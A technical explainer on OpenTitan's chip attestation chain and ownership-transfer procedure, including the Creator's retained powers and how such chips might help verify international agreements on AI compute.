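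According to OpenTitan, the advantages of a registry are that it can revoke certificates at a finer level of detail and replace a chip's certificate after an emergency ROM_EXT update. OpenTitan also says that trusting the registry is no different from trusting the Creator's CA. This is true of forgery, since either can vouch for a fake chip, but the registry's operator can also refuse to answer queries, and learns who is checking which chip if verifiers query the registry for each one. A CA can do neither once it has signed a certificate, although verifiers still need a current list of revocations.

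Open DICE also has an intermediate arrangement, in which the manufacturer keeps a database of hashes of UDS public keys and an online CA issues certificates on request if the manufacturer approves. The manufacturer can give the CA the whole list, which discloses how many devices it has made, or run a service that returns yes or no for each hash. The Android version of OpenTitan's certificates would fit this arrangement. In OpenTitan's *dice_cwt.c*, the factory exports the UDS public key without a signed certificate and leaves out the hashes of the OTP settings, so a verifier has to get the certificate and the hashes from elsewhere.

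An owner can also vouch for its own chips. After taking ownership and checking the Creator's certificate, it can sign the Owner Identity with its own CA, and its servers then need to trust only that CA. The owner is expected to keep a registry that matches each Creator Identity to its Owner Identity, so it can act if the Creator later revokes a chip. Under the current derivations, every BL0 update creates a new CDI_1 key, so the owner probably has to check and sign again after each update.

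Other designs have similar features. An Open Compute Project specification for data-centre hardware covers identity keys that several parties endorse. The device has little storage, so the verifier may have to get the intermediate certificates separately. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a Caliptra chip has separate certificate slots for the vendor, the owner and a tenant. The tenant slot would be useful to a cloud customer, who is not the owner in OpenTitan's sense.

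A verifier that distrusts the owner can't rely much on the owner's signature, because the owner's CA could certify a key that isn't in any chip. Such a verifier should require the Creator's certificate chain. This reduces privacy, because the UDS public key is unique and permanent, so two verifiers that share records can tell they are dealing with the same chip.

OpenTitan leaves privacy to the owner's software. The owner's certificate is intended only for the owner's systems, and the key manager can derive separate keys for each application that look random to everyone else. But if an application's certificate hides the chain, someone who has seen the chain must vouch for that certificate. A bank's customer might want this privacy, but an inspector counting chips under a treaty would want the permanent identifier.

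### Can an owner hide what it is running?

An owner may run any code it signs. ROM_EXT measures BL0 and certifies the measurement before BL0 starts, which is meant to prevent the owner from hiding which code it runs.

The bank's checks are unreliable if BL0 can use the CDI_0 private key. BL0 could then sign a certificate containing its own public key and the hash of firmware the bank trusts, and the certificate would pass every check.

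OpenTitan's documents are unclear about when the chip erases the private key for CDI_0. *Identities and Root Keys* requires the chip to erase it before BL0 hands over to the kernel. Read literally, that leaves the key available to BL0, which the owner wrote, and breaks Open DICE's rule about separating stages. *Secure Boot* has ROM_EXT derive all three identity keys before it jumps to BL0, but does not specify when the chip erases this one.

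The published code is clearer. ROM_EXT has a fixed part and an updatable part, and the private keys pass through the working memory of the chip's public-key accelerator:

1. In OpenTitan's *imm_section.c*, the fixed part derives the UDS key and saves its private half in the accelerator.
2. It advances the key manager using ROM_EXT's hash and derives CDI_0. If the stored CDI_0 certificate is out of date, it signs a new one with the UDS key. In both cases the CDI_0 private key then replaces the UDS private key, and only after this can the updatable part run.
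3. The updatable part hashes BL0, checks the owner's signature and measures the owner configuration.
4. It advances the key manager again and derives CDI_1. It signs a new CDI_1 certificate with the CDI_0 key if necessary, and the CDI_1 private key replaces the CDI_0 private key.
5. It removes the owner's write access to the stored certificates and jumps to BL0.

So BL0 starts with the CDI_1 private key but not the CDI_0 one. It can't derive the CDI_0 key again, because the key manager has advanced and a reset would run ROM_EXT first. OpenTitan also specifies that signing a certificate clears the saved key. A test in the *Software APIs* checks that a further signature is invalid, and that the same request produces a different key after the key manager advances. The sentence about the kernel is therefore either a mistake or left over from an earlier plan, and the argument holds for this code.

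This guarantee covers BL0 and the owner configuration, but it doesn't automatically extend to everything that runs after them. BL0 has to measure the kernel, and the kernel has to keep track of applications. An owner could sign a BL0 that starts any kernel and reports a false hash for it. A verifier could catch this only by knowing what that version of BL0 does, so it should accept only versions that it or someone it trusts has examined.

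A leaked CDI_1 key would be harder to deal with. Suppose a verifier has approved a version of BL0 with an undiscovered bug that lets the owner copy out the private key. The owner could then install different firmware and keep signing fresh random numbers with the old key. The old certificate would still verify and contain the approved hash. Raising the minimum security version stops this, but only after someone has found the bug. A measurement shows what the chip loaded at boot, so it doesn't reveal an attacker who took over the software afterwards.

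The other exception is whoever signs ROM_EXT, which is usually the Creator but can be a large owner acting as one. That party could sign a ROM_EXT that misreports BL0. But the fixed part would already have put the new ROM_EXT's hash in the CDI_0 certificate, so a verifier that checks the hash would see a release it didn't recognise. A secret order to the Creator would therefore be difficult to carry out unnoticed against such verifiers, though not against those that accept anything with the Creator's signature.

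This protection works only if the fixed part can't be changed. OpenTitan's ROM_EXT prints a notice when a chip's OTP settings don't enforce the fixed part's hash. On such a chip, the signer could replace the fixed part too, and the replacement could use the UDS key to certify a false ROM_EXT hash. The UDS certificate includes a hash of a group of OTP settings, one of which is the enforcement setting. A verifier can therefore rule out the weaker configuration if the Creator publishes which hashes correspond to which settings.

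### When a ROM_EXT update breaks the chain

An update to ROM_EXT is supposed to leave the UDS key unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed. OpenTitan warns that an update in the field may invalidate the Creator Identity and its certificate, and *Identities and Root Keys* lists this as an optional feature. Osorio's change to the ROM code, *Add ROM_EXT measurement to the keymgr*, added an OTP option that would have this effect. With the option on, the ROM puts ROM_EXT's hash into the first attestation binding, so each new ROM_EXT produces a new UDS key.

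Changing the UDS key with each ROM_EXT version improves security, because a faulty ROM_EXT that leaked the key would compromise only its own version. But the updated chip no longer has the old key, so it can't use it to vouch for the new one. Someone has to establish by other means that the new key belongs to the same chip and then enter it in a registry. Without a shared registry, OpenTitan notes, the next owner has to trust the certificate that the current owner provides. But the certificate is meant to spare the next owner from having to trust the current one.

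### What the chip can report about the rest of the machine

All three certificates describe only the chip. If the owner's firmware hashes the server's boot code, the chip can sign that hash too, but the verifier must then trust that the firmware hashed the right code.

Building the root of trust into the larger processor makes it easier to measure boot code early. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes an integrated version that boots first and then helps start the rest of the processor securely. That version could measure the other boot code before it runs, leaving less opportunity for someone to substitute different code.

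Boot measurements alone can't support a claim about an AI workload, because a hash of the code on an AI processor doesn't show how long the code ran, on what data or alongside how many other processors. To check a limit on training operations, a separate monitor would have to count them and pass the count to the chip over a connection that the machine's holder can't tamper with. The chip's certificates would then show which firmware had accepted the count, but the signature would verify even if the count were wrong.

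## How ownership passes from one party to another

An OpenTitan chip runs only firmware that its owner has signed, so selling the chip means replacing the public keys it uses to check signatures. The seller needs to know that nobody else can start the transfer, and the buyer needs to know that the seller can't regain control of the chip afterwards. OpenTitan describes the current procedure in a document it still marks as a draft, and promises there that owners can transfer chips "without assistance (or interference)" from the manufacturer.

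### The owner's keys

The owner configuration is a 2,048-byte record that contains the owner's public keys and settings, such as which areas of flash memory the firmware may write to. The chip stores this record in two pages of flash. The pages are normally identical, so that one can replace the other if it becomes corrupted. During a transfer, page 0 holds the current owner's configuration and page 1 holds the next owner's.

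| Key | What it signs | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner key | The owner configuration | Anything the owner can do, including giving the chip away |
| Unlock key | The command that opens the chip to a new configuration | Give the chip away, unless the owner's settings forbid it |
| Activate key | The command that completes a change | Little, because the new configuration also needs the owner key's signature |
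| Application keys | Firmware, starting with BL0 | Run their own firmware as if it were the owner's |

A thief would also need a way to write to the chip or send it commands.

Separate keys let the owner protect each one differently. Engineers sign every firmware release with an application key, and the activate key can be kept on an online server. The owner key is rarely needed, so it can stay in an offline HSM that requires several people's approval. If an application key leaks, the owner can sign a new configuration that replaces it, but the owner can't recover from losing control of the owner key. According to OpenTitan's *ownership_key.h*, when a signature fails the check against the unlock or activate key, the chip tries the owner key instead.

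### Five ownership states

| State | Which new configuration the chip accepts |
|---|---|
| LockedOwner | Normally none; this is the state for everyday use |
| UnlockedSelf | One from the same owner, for example to replace keys |
| UnlockedEndorsed | One from a buyer whom the current owner has named |
| UnlockedAny | One from anybody |
| Recovery | None until the Creator intervenes, because the chip has no valid owner |

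To change the chip's ownership state, someone writes a signed command to memory that survives a restart, then restarts the chip. ROM_EXT, the boot stage that the Creator signs, checks the command before any of the owner's code runs. In OpenTitan's *ownership.c*, a locked chip enters Recovery if ROM_EXT finds both configuration pages invalid.

Each command contains a *nonce*, a random 64-bit number that the chip generates and stores. ROM_EXT compares the command's nonce with the stored one and generates a new nonce after every successful command. If a company unlocks a chip, sells it and later buys it back, someone who had recorded the old unlock command couldn't reuse it, because the chance that its nonce matches the current one is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 quintillion.

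The unlock command also contains 64 bits of the chip's device identifier, so it won't work on another chip. OpenTitan's tests in *ownership_unlock_unittest.cc* check that the chip stays locked if a correctly signed command has the wrong nonce or identifier.

A company selling 10,000 servers has to sign 10,000 unlock commands, one for each chip. An earlier specification, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, describes how to automate this. A computer reads each chip's identifier and nonce and sends them to the owner's device registry, which gets a signature from a cloud key service. This is convenient, but it keeps a key online that can unlock every chip in the fleet for transfer.

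### A sale from company A to company B

Company A is selling a chip to company B. B has created its keys and sent A its public owner key. A's firmware occupies one half of the chip's flash, and the other half is free. The sale takes four restarts:

1. A signs an unlock command that contains the nonce, the device identifier and B's public owner key, and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT checks the signature against A's unlock key, stores a hash of B's key and moves the chip to UnlockedEndorsed. It also makes page 1 writable. A then ships the chip.
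2. B signs its owner configuration with its owner key, writes it to page 1 and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT accepts the configuration only if it is valid and comes from the buyer A named. It then sets up the free half of flash as B's configuration requests.
3. B signs its firmware with an application key, writes it to the free half, asks the chip to boot from there and restarts it. ROM_EXT checks the firmware and runs it.
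4. B signs an activation command with its activate key, using the new nonce, and restarts the chip. ROM_EXT copies B's configuration over A's, makes B's half of flash the primary one and returns the chip to LockedOwner.

B has no firmware on the chip at step 2, so it has to write its configuration through A's firmware or the rescue protocol, a basic interface in ROM_EXT for repairing the chip's software. A's configuration determines which rescue commands the chip accepts, so A presumably has to allow one of these methods.

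If ROM_EXT finds no valid firmware from B at the third restart, it boots A's firmware under A's configuration, and B can try again from step 2. If B's firmware has a valid signature but crashes, another restart should also bring back A's firmware, because in OpenTitan's boot code a request for the next boot applies only once. This fallback requires A's keys to stay valid until activation and A's firmware to still be there, so A shouldn't erase everything before shipping.

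Until step 4, A can also cancel the sale by signing an abort command, if it can still get the command to the chip. B should therefore not treat the chip as its own until activation succeeds. After that, OpenTitan expects B to load its own secrets and vouch for the chip's new Owner Identity.

In an open transfer, A's unlock command does not name a buyer, and the chip moves to UnlockedAny. The remaining steps are the same. An open transfer is useful for a company that sells old servers to a reseller without knowing who will end up with them. But a thief who intercepts the shipment can install their own configuration and lock the buyer out. In the endorsed sale, the thief would need B's private owner key to do this.

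### Limiting what the unlock key can do

Each owner configuration sets an *update mode*, which determines what the unlock key can do and whether the owner can update the configuration without unlocking the chip:

| Update mode | Unlock for a new owner | Unlock for the same owner | Update without unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self | No | Yes | No |
| NewVersion | No | No | Yes |
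| SelfVersion | No | Yes | Yes |

In every mode except Open, someone who steals the unlock key can't transfer ownership of the chip to anyone else. To sell the chip, the owner would presumably first have to use the owner key to sign a new configuration that switches the chip to Open.

NewVersion and SelfVersion also make it easier to update chips in the field. The chip accepts a new configuration at any time, provided the configuration has the same owner key, a valid signature and a higher version number. This avoids a drawback of UnlockedSelf, in which the chip can't open the owner's sealed data until the update is complete. SelfVersion still lets the owner unlock the chip and go back to a lower version, which helps if a new configuration is faulty.

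### What others see, and what A leaves behind

In the older specification, an unlocked chip would attest that it was unlocked instead of naming an owner. The published code doesn't do this, because OpenTitan's certificate program leaves the ownership state out of the CDI_1 certificate. After step 2 of the sale, an outside verifier would still see the hashes of A's firmware and configuration, and after step 3 it would see B's. Both sets of hashes are correct, but the verifier can't tell from them that the transfer is incomplete.

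B should probably wait until activation before recording the chip's Owner Identity. *ownership_key.h* declares a function that replaces the chip's owner secret, presumably at activation, and this would change the CDI_1 key. The same function updates a hash chain of all previous owners' keys. Someone with a complete list of past owners could check it against the chain, and an inspector could find out whether a chip had left its agreed owner and come back. But the published CDI_1 certificate doesn't include this history.

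OpenTitan's documents are inconsistent about whether activation erases A's data. The draft lists erasing A's half of flash among the effects of activation, but it also marks the activation command's field for erasing the previous owner's flash as "currently unimplemented". The field's definition in *boot_svc_ownership_activate.h* has no such warning. A should therefore erase its own secrets before unlocking the chip, as the older specification instructs. Data that A sealed to the chip should become unreadable once the owner secret changes, but anything A stored unencrypted might survive.

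The older specification has a more thorough procedure, in which the seller can request a wipe when it unlocks the chip. ROM_EXT then erases all the code and data pages available to the owner before it installs the new keys, and checks that the erasure worked. The wipe is safer for the seller, but it removes the firmware that the current procedure keeps as a fallback.

### What the older specification did differently

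The older specification has only two states, locked and unlocked. The seller unlocks the chip without naming a buyer and later signs the buyer's public keys with a separate endorsement key. Owners sign firmware with RSA-3072 keys under this specification, while the current draft uses shorter elliptic-curve keys and allows for post-quantum ones.

The Creator can also sign the buyer's keys in place of the seller. In OpenTitan's example, an owner returns an unlocked chip to the Creator for resale, and the Creator can then endorse whoever buys it without contacting the former owner again. OpenTitan states that the Creator cannot unlock a chip that still has an owner, so the Creator can't start a sale itself.

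A manufacturer can also disable ownership transfer for a whole version of a product. ROM_EXT then contains the keys that verify BL0 and doesn't need any transfer code, so the owner can't replace its firmware keys without a new ROM_EXT signed by the Creator.

### The powers the Creator keeps

Neither A nor B needs a signature from the Creator in the current procedure, so the Creator can't block an ordinary sale by refusing to endorse it. It does keep other powers:

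| Power | What the Creator can do with it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing ROM_EXT | Change the code that enforces every ownership rule | The new version has to reach the chip, and its hash appears in the CDI_0 certificate |
| Rescuing chips in Recovery | Choose the next owner, or let anyone take the chip | The chip must have lost its valid owner configuration |
| Unlocking owned chips in Open mode | Open the chip to a new owner without the current owner's consent | The owner can choose another update mode |
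| Revoking the chip's certificate | Make outsiders stop accepting the chip | The owner's own servers can rely on the owner's certificate |
| Repair token | Open the chip for debugging | The hardware first erases the owner's flash |

In OpenTitan's *ownership_unlock.c*, a locked chip in Open mode accepts a transfer command signed with either the owner's unlock key or a *recovery key*, which *ownership_key.h* describes as a Silicon Creator key for chips that have no valid owner. Accepting the recovery key on an owned chip contradicts both the older specification and the draft, which requires the current owner's signature. The project's tests expect chips to accept it, so this doesn't look like a mistake. In a code comment, a developer mentions a plan to control whether chips accept the recovery key in this case.

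This may help an owner that has lost its keys, since the Creator could free the owner's chips. The Creator would still have to get the command to the chip, and the owner can restrict which commands the rescue protocol accepts. The Creator also wouldn't gain access to sealed data. But an owner that wants the independence OpenTitan is meant to provide should avoid Open mode except during a sale.

Changing the update mode doesn't protect against a malicious ROM_EXT, because ROM_EXT enforces the update mode. *ownership.c* already has a place where the maker of a product version can add code that installs or updates an owner configuration at boot. The developers describe it as a temporary measure for existing chips and for development. The signer of ROM_EXT could use similar code to replace an owner's keys without the owner's signature.

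OpenTitan doesn't let owners replace ROM_EXT because a seller could otherwise leave behind a version that kept the seller's keys valid after the sale. The buyer therefore has to trust the Creator but none of the previous owners. If a large owner signs ROM_EXT in place of the Creator, its buyers have to trust that owner instead.

Owners also rely on the Creator to fix ROM_EXT's bugs. A bug in the transfer code could let someone take over a chip without any of the keys. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) includes ownership changes among the inputs that an attacker might control. The researchers used AI agents to search the code of OpenTitan, Caliptra and a third open project, and maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs across the three.

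Caliptra's design also gives the manufacturer an override key for catastrophic failures. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* ranks it as the most privileged key in the system. Without something like it, a chip with a corrupted ownership record would be permanently unusable.

### What an outside verifier can prevent

Suppose a country has agreed to run certain monitoring firmware in its AI data centres, with OpenTitan chips attesting to it. If the country holds the owner keys, the chip doesn't prevent it from signing different firmware and restarting. An inspector would see the new hash only by requesting an attestation while that firmware was running. The country could reinstall the agreed version before the next inspection.

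*Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses several ways to show that firmware hasn't been swapped. One is to request attestations at random times and require fast answers, which leaves less time to swap the firmware. Another is a secure hardware counter that records every swap. OpenTitan's ownership nonce and history wouldn't serve as this counter, because they change with ownership commands, not with each new version of BL0. Sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, could show whether the machine had stopped running.

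A different approach is to limit what the firmware allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of refusing training runs that use more than 16 GPUs in parallel. The firmware would need rollback protection, so that nobody could reinstall an older version without the limit. OpenTitan's rollback protection stops a thief but not the owner, because a boot command can only raise the minimum security version, while the owner can reset it with a new configuration.

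If the verifier holds the owner keys and all the application keys, the country can't install its own BL0 or transfer the chip, though it can still switch the chip off or refuse an update. The verifier should choose an update mode that forbids transfers, so that neither a stolen unlock key nor the Creator's recovery key can release the chip.

The country would then depend on the verifier for every bug fix, and Google wants ownership transfer to end that kind of dependence. The verifier might also sign firmware that spies on the country or disables its machines. One compromise is for the verifier to sign only a small BL0 that both sides have inspected. BL0 would measure the country's own software and then run it. This would work only if BL0 could enforce the agreed limits on whatever ran after it.

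The parties could also hold the owner key jointly. OpenTitan suggests that an owner might require several people to approve each use of the key. Rival states could do the same with an HSM they all trust, or with a signing method in which nobody ever has the whole key. They would have to protect the application keys in the same way, because one valid signature is enough to run new firmware.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) name OpenTitan as a possible component of AI chips that rival states could trust. They consider several ways to approve changes to the rules, including a supermajority vote and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. For states that can't agree on one trusted chip, they suggest two security processors, one from each bloc, in a device that locks down if their outputs differ. Each bloc could control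 its own processor's keys, but either could stop the device by making its processor produce a different output.

Joint control of the owner keys doesn't limit whoever signs ROM_EXT. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the same concern about chip designers' usual authority to sign firmware updates, and concludes that the parties probably need a secure way to revoke the designer's keys. Revocation is difficult in OpenTitan because the ROM checks ROM_EXT's signature at every boot, so revoking the key that signed the installed version would prevent the chip from starting. The parties could instead revoke the unused keys and put the remaining private key under joint control, but they would have to be sure that the Creator hadn't kept a copy.
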